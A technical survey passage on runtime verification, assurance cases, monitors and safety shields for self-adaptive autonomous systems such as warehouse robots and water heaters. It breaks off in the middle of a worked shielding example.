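# Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Autonomous Systems

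## Self-adaptive systems and the layer that checks them

A self-adaptive system changes its own configuration, plans or control rules while it runs, with little or no help from a human operator, so that it keeps meeting its goals when conditions change. Examples include a web service that adds servers as traffic grows and a delivery robot that switches between settings for different pavements and weather. Engineers normally test and approve a system before deploying it, but a self-adaptive system keeps changing after approval, so some of the checking has to happen during operation. One way to do this is to add a checking layer, which is separate from the decision-making software and can permit, block or replace its decisions at runtime. Safety engineers have long used such monitors on machines that stay the same, but it is less clear how much protection they give when the machine keeps changing.

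### The managed system and the adaptation loop

*ActivFORMS* (2019), a paper on building self-adaptive systems from formal models, notes that the field has no commonly agreed definition of self-adaptation. Much recent work uses a two-part definition by the software engineer Danny Weyns, which Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, take as their starting point. Seen from outside, the system handles changes and uncertainties on its own. Seen from inside, it has two parts. The managed system does the work in the world, such as carrying parcels. The adaptation loop watches the managed system and its surroundings and changes the managed system when needed. (Much of the literature calls the loop the "managing system".)

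Self-adaptation is distinct from autonomy. Diemert and Weber point out that an adaptive thermostat is self-adaptive despite having very little autonomy, while a delivery robot that navigates on its own is not self-adaptive if it has a single fixed configuration.

The standard form of the loop comes from IBM. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) feared that computing systems were becoming too complex for administrators to install, tune and repair by hand, and proposed software managers to do this work. Each manager runs four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge, hence the name MAPE-K.

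In an example with invented figures, a warehouse robot carries bins from storage racks to packing stations. Its managed system is the motors, the sensors and the navigation software, which follows a speed cap of 1.2 metres per second and rules about which aisles to use. One afternoon, the battery is at 35% and a shift change has filled the main aisle with people and forklifts.

- **Monitor.** The loop records the battery charge and the time the robot spends waiting at junctions, and updates the shared knowledge, which also holds a map, the positions of the chargers and a model of how much energy each route costs.
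- **Analyse.** It compares the forecast with its goals. The robot should finish six more deliveries and reach a charger with 15% left, but on present settings the model predicts 9%. The loop therefore generates adaptation options, meaning configurations or plans that it could choose next: slow down and stay in the main aisle, take the longer but empty outer aisle at 1.8 metres per second, or go and charge now.
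- **Plan.** It ranks the options, picks the outer aisle, and works out the order of the steps.
- **Execute.** It loads the new route rules and, once the robot has left the main aisle, raises the speed cap. Then the cycle starts again.

The order in that last step matters because, if the cap rises first, the robot spends several seconds at 1.8 metres per second among people, even though the old and new settings are each safe where they apply. In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) ask that a system's requirements hold before, during and after an adaptation. Diemert and Weber likewise count an adaptation as safe only if both the new configuration and the steps that lead to it are safe.

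Research robots already work much like this. In *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning* (2019), a mobile robot's knowledge base holds a map with charging stations, the robot's speed and battery level, and models of its power consumption. When the robot meets an obstacle or fails to carry out an instruction, the loop signals an error, cancels the current instructions and sends a new plan.

### Why testing before release is not enough

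The warehouse robot might have five possible speed caps, ten possible charge levels at which it heads for a charger, and twelve aisles that its rules can open or close, which makes 5 × 10 × 2¹² = 204,800 configurations. Testing each one for five minutes would take almost two years of continuous running and would cover only one pattern of traffic on one kind of floor.

Kephart and Chess expected this problem and thought it virtually impossible to build test systems that capture the size and complexity of real ones. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) rule out exhaustive testing as the main method for autonomous systems generally, and add that some conditions are "unknown unknowns" that no designer thought to model. Road trials do not solve the problem either, because makers would have to run unverified vehicles for a very long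 time to show statistically that a vehicle has fewer than one accident per million hours.

Operators can reduce the problem by restricting where the system may run, for example to fair weather and a few familiar streets. Diemert and Weber grant that this helps, but it makes the system less useful, and the permitted streets change too. In their example, a city paints some kerbs bright red to mark no-stopping zones, and a delivery robot may then no longer recognise the edge of the pavement.

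All of this applies to any machine in a varied environment, but a self-adaptive system can also change after testing, so the system on the warehouse floor may differ from the one in the test report. Cheng and colleagues describe adaptation as replacing one program, suited to one set of conditions, with another. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a shift of responsibility, in which the system makes changes at runtime that engineers used to make during development. The paper lists model drift as one source of uncertainty. As a system adapts, the models that describe it can fall out of date, and later decisions are then based on a description of an earlier system.

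Cheng and colleagues observe that checking at runtime leaves far fewer states to explore, because many variables that are open during development have definite values once the system runs. A robot's checker, for example, need only consider the current battery charge, the current traffic and the available options. But the check must finish before the robot needs the result, and even a few variables can produce more options than the adaptation loop can analyse in that time. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023) uses a learned model to narrow the set of options.

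### Parameters, structure and learning

How hard a change is to check depends partly on what changes. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, distinguishes adaptation at the level of parameters, modules and the whole system. A new speed cap for the warehouse robot is a parameter change because the same software runs with a different number. Replacing its route planner with another program, or switching from laser to camera navigation, is a structural change, and the new connections it creates between components can fail. Learning differs from both because nobody specifies the new behaviour in advance. For example, a robot that retrains its energy model every night runs a new model each day. Learning can also be used within the adaptation loop itself. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) surveys this use of language models and other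 generative models, organised by MAPE-K step.

For safety, though, the size of the change may matter less than whether engineers could examine it beforehand. Diemert and Weber classify adaptations on that basis, using a water heater as their example. In the example, a hazard occurs if the outgoing water exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds.

Their mildest type covers adaptations that cannot affect safety, for instance because an independent monitor will close a valve and cut the power in time. The second type covers adaptations that do affect safety but use only options that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions where the heater may operate, such as ten preset controller settings. In the third type, each preset is safe only under stated conditions. For example, one aggressive setting suits fast inflow below 2 °C, so the loop must first check that the inflow meets those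 conditions. In the last type, the loop rewrites the neural network that controls the heater. No one can list all the possible networks, so the loop has to evaluate each candidate at runtime, with some chance of error.

Under this scheme, a parameter change can fall into any of the four categories. Even an infinite range of numerical settings is acceptable as a preset if someone has proved the whole range safe.

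### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the system and its specification meet the need they were made for. Suppose the warehouse robot must not exceed 1.2 metres per second within three metres of a person. The robot could pass verification by obeying this limit but fail validation because 1.2 metres per second is too fast on a wet floor with 40 kilograms of glass on board.

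Runtime verification checks the behaviour of a running system against a formal property. Here the property would be that whenever the distance *d* to the nearest person is below 3, the speed *v* is at most 1.2. A small program, the monitor, reads *d* and *v* from the moving robot and reports any violation. Runtime assurance adds a trusted fallback, an action or controller that takes over when the monitor reports a violation.

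An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and environment. Engineers have traditionally written it once, before release. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that these fixed arguments may go out of date as operating conditions change, and proposes cases that change with the system.

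### Where a checking layer sits and what it can do

A checking layer can examine an adaptation before it takes effect, each action as the system is about to perform it, or the behaviour that follows. In each position it may have the power to permit, to block or to replace. For the warehouse robot the combinations look like this:

| Position | Permit | Block | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the proposed adaptation | The new speed cap and route rules take effect | The robot keeps its current settings | The layer installs a cap of 1.2 instead of 1.8 |
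| On each action | The robot turns into the aisle | The robot waits at the junction | The layer sends a braking command instead |
| On observed behaviour afterwards | The new settings stay in force | The layer withdraws the settings and halts the robot | The layer restores the last settings that worked |

A check on the proposed adaptation usually has the most time but relies on a forecast. A check on each action uses current data, but it has only milliseconds to run and can miss harm that builds up. For example, each movement may be safe while the robot drains its battery far from a charger. The best-known checker of individual actions is probably the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter aircraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use it as their leading example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path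 and, if the path meets the ground, takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Checking behaviour after an adaptation gives the best information but the least control, because the first bad result has already happened. That may be tolerable for software. Kephart and Chess imagine an accounting system that installs five new modules, detects faulty output from three of them within minutes, and goes back to the old version. But if a robot has hit someone, going back to an earlier version does not undo the harm.

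Designers can combine these positions. In Diemert and Weber's water heater with the changing neural network, every candidate network must first pass a set of simulated scenarios. After the change, the loop measures how long the water stays within 5% of the 90 °C limit and resets the controller if the total passes a threshold, such as 60 seconds in an hour. People can also fill some of the positions. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, distinguishes a human in the loop, who does part of the adaptation work, from a human on the loop, who observes and steps in only when necessary. A shift supervisor could approve new route rules, but not every steering movement.

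### What decides whether the layer can be trusted

Suppose the battery has aged and the energy model overestimates the robot's range, so the planner picks the long outer aisle. A checking layer that uses the same model will permit this choice, whereas one with its own voltage sensor might catch the error. The errors a layer can detect therefore depend on its data sources as much as on its rules. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees based on a model no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from it. They also emphasize testing the checker's inputs, since a navigation fault could otherwise cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

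A layer with poor sensing can miss a hazard and permit a choice it should have blocked, or intervene needlessly and override a safe choice. Designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but needless interventions can also lead users to turn off the protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

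A checking layer must detect a hazard early enough for the robot to avoid it. A robot moving at 1.8 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.6 metres to stop. If the layer waits until a person is one metre away, the robot cannot stop before reaching them. Computation also takes time. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a low-cost ground robot that runs its adaptation loop inside the control cycle because a separate manager would add too much delay. This makes the design somewhat less modular, and a separate checker on the same hardware would presumably have the same delay problem.

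When a monitor detects a problem, something has to take over. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes but cannot determine by itself whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether. Even stopping can be unsafe. A warehouse robot that stops across a fire exit creates a new hazard, and every stopped robot gets in the way of the others. *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022) tested 100 robots in 50 trials, with up to a fifth of them frozen in place, and the rest found ways around them. However, the planner knew from the start which robots had failed, and detecting failures in a real warehouse might take time. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers need a fallback such as a safe holding circle. For software agents that work on long-lived engineering designs, *Trustworthy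 Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) argues that there may be no single safe controller.

In Hobbs and colleagues' account, the strongest reason for a separate checking layer is that it can be much simpler than the controller it guards. Engineers verify it once and need not repeat the work when the controller changes, which suits self-adaptive systems well. This benefit depends on the adaptation loop being unable to alter or disable the checker, which Diemert and Weber explicitly require the safety argument to show. The benefit also weakens as the checker grows more capable. Weyns and colleagues require that a model checker (a program that searches a system's possible states for violations) have its own certification before anyone relies on it at runtime. Leahy and colleagues consider systems that would update their own verification, and concede that someone would then have to verify the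 verifier. This regress is fairly easy to avoid with a simple speed limiter, but not with a checker that simulates neural networks.

### The kinds of evidence

Design proposals describe how to build a checking layer but give little information about how well it would work. Proofs give firmer results, but only within their assumptions. Some cover a runtime checker, as in the Simplex architecture, which switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. Others cover process correctness, meaning that the decision procedure met its specification given the information it had. Process correctness does not rule out system failure, in which the whole system causes the harm it was meant to avoid. Probability arguments estimate how much a second layer adds when both layers can fail. Experiments count missed hazards and needless interventions under conditions the researchers chose. Service records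 and accident reports cover real operation, but mostly of protective systems whose rules stayed fixed while they ran. Surveys of practice record what engineers do, and approval rules set out what regulators will accept.

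## Proposals for verification inside the adaptation loop

In *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Tamura, Villegas and colleagues (2013) propose a design that puts checks inside the adaptation loop. The design grew out of part of a discussion on engineering self-adaptive software at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in October 2010. They argue that because the system takes over some of the redesigning, it must also take over some of the testing. The exception is a system that only switches among a few configurations, since engineers can verify each of them beforehand.

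One proposal uses the example of a cloud-based online shop that needs different capacity on ordinary days, during promotions and on Black Friday. Its adaptation loop adds or removes software components according to the calendar and the popularity of special offers on social networks.

### Viability zones

A viability zone is the set of states in which the system meets its requirements and keeps the properties its designers want. Engineers describe it using measurable variables and the acceptable values of each. Each goal can have its own zone, and in the simplest case the overall zone is where they all overlap.

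The warehouse robot is inside its zone when it keeps to the speed limit near people and the model predicts it will reach a charger with at least 15% of its battery left. On the afternoon of the shift change, the model predicts 9%, so the robot is outside the zone and the loop starts searching for another configuration.

The zone can also change. In the online shop, the retailer later negotiates limits on response time, and the limit for premium customers is 90% of the limit for everyone else. The loop must then measure something it did not measure before. The same would happen if the warehouse manager decided that urgent orders must arrive within four minutes, because the robot did not previously time its deliveries. Tamura and colleagues want the system to generate new checks automatically when its zone changes, but they leave the method to future research.

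### Checks at each stage of the loop

The main addition is a "runtime validator and verifier" at the planning stage. It checks every plan before the loop carries it out. Additional monitors at the monitoring stage oversee these checks and run any that the verifier has postponed. The analysis stage has no checker of its own, and the execution stage receives only plans that have passed.

Suppose the robot's planner puts two steps in the wrong order, so that the plan raises the speed cap before the robot has left the main aisle. The verifier checks each step, finds the mistake and rejects the plan. The planner swaps the two steps, the energy model predicts 17% charge at the end, and the new plan passes.

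Some properties are easy to check before a change, such as whether every component will still have the connections it needs. Others, such as actual throughput, need measurements afterwards. Tamura and colleagues make an exception for safety-critical systems, where the loop must determine whether a change would take the system out of the viability zone before applying it. To save time, they suggest checking the most probable next states in advance. While the robot drives down the outer aisle, for example, its verifier could examine what to do if the charger is occupied. This only helps if the state that occurs is among those checked.

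A structural change can also corrupt information. If the robot replaces its route planner with one that stores the map in a different format, the conversion must preserve the list of closed aisles, so the design requires a check on that step too.

Under the proposed all-or-nothing rule, an adaptation either finishes successfully or, if its plan fails the check, leaves the system in its previous safe state. But that state may no longer be safe. The robot began to adapt because its old settings would leave it with too little charge, and blocking the new plan returns it to those settings. The online shop might similarly be left with slow pages on Black Friday. The robot needs a fallback inside the zone, perhaps going to charge at once, and the rule does not provide one.

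Engineers had implemented the shop's reconfiguration mechanism, and Tamura had built structural checks of this kind in separate work. The complete loop with its added checks was still a proposal, and the chapter reports no tests of it.

### Keeping a model in step with the system

To check a plan before the system carries it out, the verifier needs a description of the system to test it on. Cheng and colleagues base their design on "models at runtime", descriptions that the software updates while the system operates. Changes can pass in either direction between the model and the system. The model's battery value falls as the robot's battery drains, and when the loop changes the speed cap in the model, the robot's real cap changes too.

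Cheng and colleagues replace the shared knowledge in MAPE-K with three groups of runtime models, covering the goals, the possible adaptations and what to monitor. They also give all four stages an assurance task, whereas Tamura and colleagues had concentrated on two. After the execution stage applies a plan, for instance, a further check tests whether the system is still in a safe state. Some parts of the loop already existed as working tools, such as AMOEBA-RT, which monitors a running system for violations of properties that its adaptations should preserve. The combined loop was only a design, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that few runtime models had been made specifically for assurance.

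They also state that the quality of the checks depends directly on the quality of the models. *Emergence-as-Code as a Foundation for Reliable Self-Governance* (Krasnovsky, 2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with a sample web application for a veterinary practice. The application uses a circuit breaker, a software switch that stops calls to a service after repeated failures. In the experiment, the breaker on one copy of the application's gateway stayed open after the service behind it had recovered. Every component looked healthy, but that copy, which handled 1% of the traffic, answered requests without including each pet's visit history.

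The requirement was that 99.5% of these requests return the history, but only 99% did. A model that still assumed a closed breaker gave 100% in all 20 runs, so a checker relying on it would have passed a system that violated the requirement. Although the breaker is a simple adaptation, the model was wrong because it had not been updated to reflect it. A second model, which inferred the change from measurements, gave the correct 99% in every run.

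The result is narrow. The fault stayed constant throughout each run, and a formula with the correct wiring entered by hand did just as well. When Krasnovsky supplied ambiguous or contradictory evidence, the updated model returned no figure. That seems better than a confident error, but a checking layer must still either permit the change and risk missing a hazard, or block it and risk intervening needlessly.

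### Properties of the adaptation process

A viability zone describes where the managed system should be but gives little information about how well the loop gets it there. *A Framework for Evaluating Quality-Driven Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Villegas, Müller and colleagues, 2011) lists nine properties for judging the adaptation process itself, several of them from control theory. The table gives six, with warehouse examples added.

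| Property | Warehouse example | When engineers can check it | Where they observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The robot settles on one aisle and stops switching | At runtime | Managed system |
| Settling time | Acceptable settings return within 20 seconds | At runtime | Both |
| Small overshoot | A speed correction does not go far past its target | At runtime | Managed system |
| Robustness | The loop keeps working when a sensor fails | At runtime | Adaptation loop |
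| Termination | Planning always comes to an end | Before release | Adaptation loop |
| Consistency | Components still fit together after a change | Both | Managed system |

The other three are accuracy, scalability and security, which engineers also have to check at runtime. Termination is therefore the only one of the nine properties that they can check entirely before release.

These properties can be poor even when the qualities of the managed system are acceptable, and vice versa. For example, the robot might move to the outer aisle, return when the main aisle empties, and leave again when it refills, repeating this every two minutes. If each configuration is inside the viability zone, a verifier that examines one plan at a time will approve every switch, because the fault is in the sequence rather than in any single plan. Conversely, a loop can settle quickly and smoothly on a speed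 that is too high for a wet floor.

Villegas and colleagues link each property to ordinary software qualities so that engineers can use existing measures. In their version of this mapping, Cheng and colleagues link safety to stability, and availability to robustness and settling time. They count settling time from the moment the loop detects a need to adapt, so a robot that takes two minutes to notice the crowd and ten seconds to respond has a settling time of ten seconds. This measure leaves out the two-minute detection delay, which matters more for a safety argument.

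### Perpetual assurances

If checks continue after release, someone has to add their results to the assurance case. Weyns and colleagues propose "perpetual assurances", in which people and the system keep producing evidence for as long as the system operates. Engineers gather evidence before release about the parts of the system that uncertainty hardly affects, and the rest of the evidence comes from operation.

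They list ten requirements, and the one on timing is probably the most demanding. The assurance case must be updated before the system does anything the previous version of the case did not cover. Read strictly, this requirement makes the assurance case a checking layer, because the robot could not enter the outer aisle at 1.8 metres per second until the argument for doing so was ready. Yet updating the case must not interfere with the robot's normal operation, and human auditors must be able to read the result.

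One way to meet the deadline is to do the time-consuming mathematics beforehand. Suppose each time the robot tries to cross a junction, it succeeds with probability *s*, has to try again with probability *r*, and otherwise gives up. Its chance of eventually crossing is *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* + …, which equals *s*/(1 − *r*). Engineers can derive this formula before release, and the robot then only has to measure *s* and *r* and do one division. With *s* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.15, the chance is 0.94. If crowding reduces *s* to 0.70, the chance falls to 0.82, below a required 0.90.

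The formula depends on the structure of the system, so a new route planner may need a new formula. Weyns and colleagues therefore suggest this method mainly for systems whose structure stays the same. Where the structure changes often, they favour simulating many runs and using statistics to judge whether the requirement holds. This is less exact but needs no new derivation. Another option is to verify a safe region before release and check at runtime only that the next state lies within it.

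Researchers had already built many of these techniques separately. One of them, ActivFORMS, runs verified models of the loop directly. Weyns and colleagues added the requirements, criteria for comparing methods, and a shared test problem. In that problem, a wearable device sends a patient's vital signs for analysis and can change the medication or call an ambulance. Several companies offer each service, and each promises a maximum failure rate. The loop counts actual failures and chooses the cheapest combination that keeps the overall failure rate within a limit.

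Counting failures is a slow way to estimate how often rare ones occur. To be 95% confident that an alarm service fails less than once in a thousand calls, the loop needs to observe about 3,000 calls in a row without a failure. Emergency calls are rare, so the service could deteriorate and cause harm long before the loop had observed enough calls to detect the change.

### Testing the loop itself

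All these designs assume that the loop's own software works. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (Hänsel, Vogel and Giese, 2018) proposes testing the loop's steps separately, before the whole system exists. An engineer gives the analysis step a model in which one component is missing, then compares the output with a model in which that component has the correct fault label. The engineer tests the planning step the same way.

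Monitoring and execution are harder to test because monitoring reads from the real software and execution acts on it. Hänsel and colleagues test them as a pair. They apply a model to the software and check whether the monitor reads the same model back. They point out that two faults can hide each other. In the warehouse, the execution step might fail to lower the speed cap while the monitor records the cap that the loop requested instead of the robot's actual speed. The test would then pass even though the model showed 1.2 and the robot was moving at 1.8.

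Hänsel and colleagues expect such pairs of faults to be uncommon and to become less likely as engineers run more varied tests. That is reasonable for two unrelated bugs, but in the speed-cap example, every test that uses the same monitor would miss the fault, and only a separate measurement of speed would find it.

They built a tool for the one-step tests and a simulator of an online marketplace, which helped find faults in the adaptation logic of research and student projects. The simulator's random behaviour made interesting failures hard to repeat. They planned to test during live operation but had not yet done so. Cheng and colleagues describe another tool, Veritas, which adjusts test cases as the system reconfigures so that they stay relevant.

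Testing a running system can disturb it. Tamura and colleagues suggest testing a copy of a component, or waiting until few people are using the original. Copying works well for web software, but testing a robot's brakes requires the real robot and an empty aisle.

### Linking proofs to the assurance case

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* aims to connect formal verification to the assurance case so that a change in one leads to a change in the other. The framework covers design, operation and later modification. During operation, each claim would have a confidence score, and a score below a threshold such as 0.95 would reopen the claim. After a modification, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence according to its cost and importance for safety.

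Only the design stage exists so far. Its main product is a plugin for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the plugin reruns PRISM and rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to manually link the results from a second verification tool and add the labels that will connect claims to runtime monitors, which are future work.

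The example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A "safety wrapper" sits between its navigation software and its motors. The wrapper allows full speed at safe radiation levels, slows the robot at a warning level, and stops it at a critical level. Formal checks of the model showed, among other things, that the wrapper cannot deadlock.

The example also shows that automatic updating can leave a validation error in place. One property is described as meaning that warning-level radiation always triggers the cautious mode, but its formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in cautious mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second would satisfy the formula. The plugin can rerun the calculation whenever something changes, but a person has to notice that the formula doesn't match the description.

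The critical level raises a similar question. In the model, the robot stops where it is and waits for recovery, but the paper's discussion of regulation describes an immediate withdrawal. A proof can confirm that the robot stops, but the people who run the site have to decide whether it should stop in the most radioactive part of the building.

### Inside or outside the loop

The main objection to all of these designs is that a checker inside the loop relies on the same knowledge as the rest of the loop, so it repeats the loop's mistakes and adds less protection than it seems to. For example, if that knowledge doesn't account for the ageing of the robot's battery, the planner and the checker will both be wrong.

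Tamura and colleagues describe arrangements in which the adaptation loop updates the runtime models its verifiers use, and the verifiers then change to match. Their proposal also requires a check on those updates. But if the loop has learned something false, the error may affect both its plans and the standard used to judge them.

Tamura and colleagues put the checks inside the adaptation loop because the managed system has no information about its surroundings or about how well it is meeting its goals. The loop contains the plan, the goals and the forecasts. A verifier there can catch errors of reasoning even when it uses all the same facts as the planner, as it did when it found the speed cap rising too early. It is much worse at catching errors of fact.

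Sayre (2017), in *A Runtime Verification and Validation Framework for Self-Adaptive Software*, put the checks in a second loop around the adaptation loop. The system was an online purchasing application that added or removed servers as demand changed. The first loop monitored conditions outside the application, while the second monitored the quality of service inside it and corrected the first when it missed its goals. Performance improved even though the second loop used simple rules that did not change as the system adapted. Sayre was balancing customer satisfaction against cost, so this is not evidence about preventing accidents. However, the second loop used different data from the first, and engineers can verify a simple, fixed outer loop once and leave it alone. Hobbs and colleagues claim the same advantage for separate monitors.

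A checker outside the system may still depend on that system for its information. The nuclear robot's safety wrapper is a separate component with its own verified rules, but the navigation software classifies the sensor readings as "safe", "warning" or "critical". If the navigation software reports "safe" beside a radiation source, the wrapper will allow full speed, as its specification requires. Giving the wrapper its own radiation sensor would help more than another proof of its rules.

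An outer layer also has less information about the system's task. A laser scanner connected directly to a speed limiter can hold the warehouse robot to 1.2 metres per second near people without using its route. It cannot predict whether the robot will reach a charger after six more deliveries, because that requires a model of the battery and the aisles. Engineers could build a second, independent model for the outer layer, but they would then have to keep both models consistent with the robot.

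## Proofs of what a runtime checker can enforce

Even with good sensors and a correct specification, a runtime checker cannot enforce every requirement. For some requirements it can never reach a verdict, however long the system runs, and others require abilities it lacks. Computer scientists have proved several of these limits, and control engineers have proved conditions under which a system always switches to a fallback in time. How useful these proofs are for a self-adaptive system depends on which of their assumptions an adaptation can change.

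### What a finite run can settle

However long a monitor watches a system, it has seen only a finite run. A safety property rules out something bad, and a finite run can be enough to show that it has been violated. Once the warehouse robot has exceeded its speed limit near a person, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as the robot reaching a charger. No finite run can violate it, because the robot might still get there.

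In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give a monitor three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. Suppose a robot must not leave its dock until it has passed a self-test. The verdict is "undecided" while the robot waits at the dock. It becomes "violated" if the robot leaves before passing the test, and "satisfied" once the robot passes, whatever it does afterwards. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to give a misleading answer while the robot was waiting.

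A monitor can never return the verdict "satisfied" for a permanent speed limit, because the robot could break the limit in the next second. A year without a reported violation shows only that the robot stayed within the limit for that year.

A runtime checker can never reach a verdict on some properties. The standard example is the property that *p* happens infinitely often. Suppose *p* is a brake check. After any finite run, the robot could go on to check its brakes every day or never check them again, so the verdict stays undecided. The practical remedy is to add a deadline for each check.

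The requirement "the robot checks its brakes at least once every 24 hours" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation once 24 hours pass without a check. The usual three verdicts leave a wide range of formulas undecided, so *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) proposes a finer set for requirements without a natural deadline.

Bauer and colleagues prove that monitors can usefully check more than pure safety properties. For example, "the robot never exceeds its speed cap and eventually reaches a charger" combines safety and liveness, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as the robot exceeds the cap.

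To build a monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate the property and its negation into automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions. They find the states from which each could still come true, then merge the two automata into one machine that outputs a verdict after every event. The machine reports that the property is satisfied or violated as soon as the events so far determine it. In the worst case, the machine's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for a standard collection of common specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

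This construction uses no model of the system, so the proof still holds if the system gets a new route planner or a retrained energy model. But the proof assumes that events keep their meaning. If an adaptation installs a module that reports "self-test passed" when the test has only started, the monitor's verdicts will be correct for the reported events but may be wrong about what the system did.

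### Stopping, suppressing and inserting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe each step of a program and terminate it if the next step would break the rule. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

What a monitor can enforce is limited by what it can observe. It observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs. For instance, whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different. The monitor also cannot observe the future, so it cannot allow bad behavior on the assumption that the program will later correct it. And it has to reject a bad run after a finite time.

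As with the brake check, Schneider's availability requirement is a safety property only if it sets a fixed maximum wait, rather than just ruling out waiting forever. But he notes that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. With a time limit, for example, a monitor can observe time passing but cannot stop it. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's setting by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For a robot, the second group includes a person stepping into the aisle and the robot's own momentum.

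A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the program, or insert actions of their own. For example, a stock system might have to issue an invoice for every item it removes. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot safely let the removal go first, because the program might crash before it issues the invoice. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the removal back until the program issues the invoice, then release both. This rule is not a safety property, because a later invoice can repair the violation caused by a removal on its own.

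A runtime checker can hold back actions such as issuing an invoice, but it can rarely hold back a machine's actions. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Shield Synthesis* that a checker on a hardware controller cannot delay the output or halt, and must correct a wrong output at once without knowing what comes next.

Schneider's result also implies that two halting monitors can run side by side and enforce both their rules, because stopping a program early never breaks a safety property. Physical checkers can conflict. For example, one might require a robot to brake while another requires it to clear a fire exit. A checker that replaces actions therefore needs a guarantee that some acceptable action will always be available.

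Schneider's theorem holds for any program, including one that has adapted, but an adaptation can leave the monitor unable to meet the theorem's conditions. If a new component sends commands straight to the motors, the monitor no longer observes every step and cannot stop the ones it misses.

### Generating a shield

Bloem and colleagues provide the missing guarantee with a shield, a small component that software generates from a specification. Together, the shield and controller must always obey the specification, and the shield must change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

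One example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and the green light may not switch directly from one road to the other. The controller may be far too complex to verify, with sensors for cars, buttons for pedestrians and timing that depends on the weather, but the shield only has to enforce these three rules.

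If the controller outputs two greens, the shield has to choose a legal output and also infer which legal output the controller should have given, so that it can judge the next one. In the design by Bloem and colleagues, the shield tracks every legal possibility and counts a second error only when later outputs fit none of them. Once a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield can deviate from the controller for at most *k* steps. If the controller errs again during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

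The procedure never examines the controller, so the same shield works with any controller that has the same inputs and outputs. Bloem and colleagues consider this attractive for certification.

### A water tank worked by hand

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extends shields to controllers that learn by trial and error in a physical environment. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The whole calculation is short enough to follow by hand for a smaller tank that behaves the same way.

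The water level must stay between 1 and 9. In each step, an open valve changes the level by 0 to +2, depending on how much water people draw off, and a closed valve changes it by −1 to 0.

The procedure first turns the specification into an automaton that records the history needed to check the rule. It then uses an abstract model of the environment, which here consists of the two ranges of change. The model leaves out the heater and the habits of the people using the water, because neither can make the level change by an amount outside those ranges.

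Together, the automaton and the model define a safety game. The system chooses the valve position, the environment chooses any change the model allows, and the system loses if the level ever leaves the range from 1 to 9. The game treats the environment as an opponent so that the analysis covers every case. The winning region contains the states from which the system has a strategy for never losing, whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in the same way. The shield permits an action only if every possible response keeps the game inside the winning region.

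If the valve can switch freely, a checker needs to look only one step ahead. An open valve could raise the level from 8 to 10 or from 9 to 11, so the valve may not be open at either 8 or 9. A closed valve could lower the level from 1 to 0, so the valve may not be closed at 1. Every level still has at least one permitted position, so all nine are in the winning region.

Now suppose that, to limit wear, the valve must hold each new position for three steps. A checker that looks one step ahead would let the valve open at level 5, because the level can rise no higher than 7. After the second step it may be 9, still within the limit. The checker first detects the danger at this point, but no safe action remains, because the valve must stay open for one more step and the level can reach 11.

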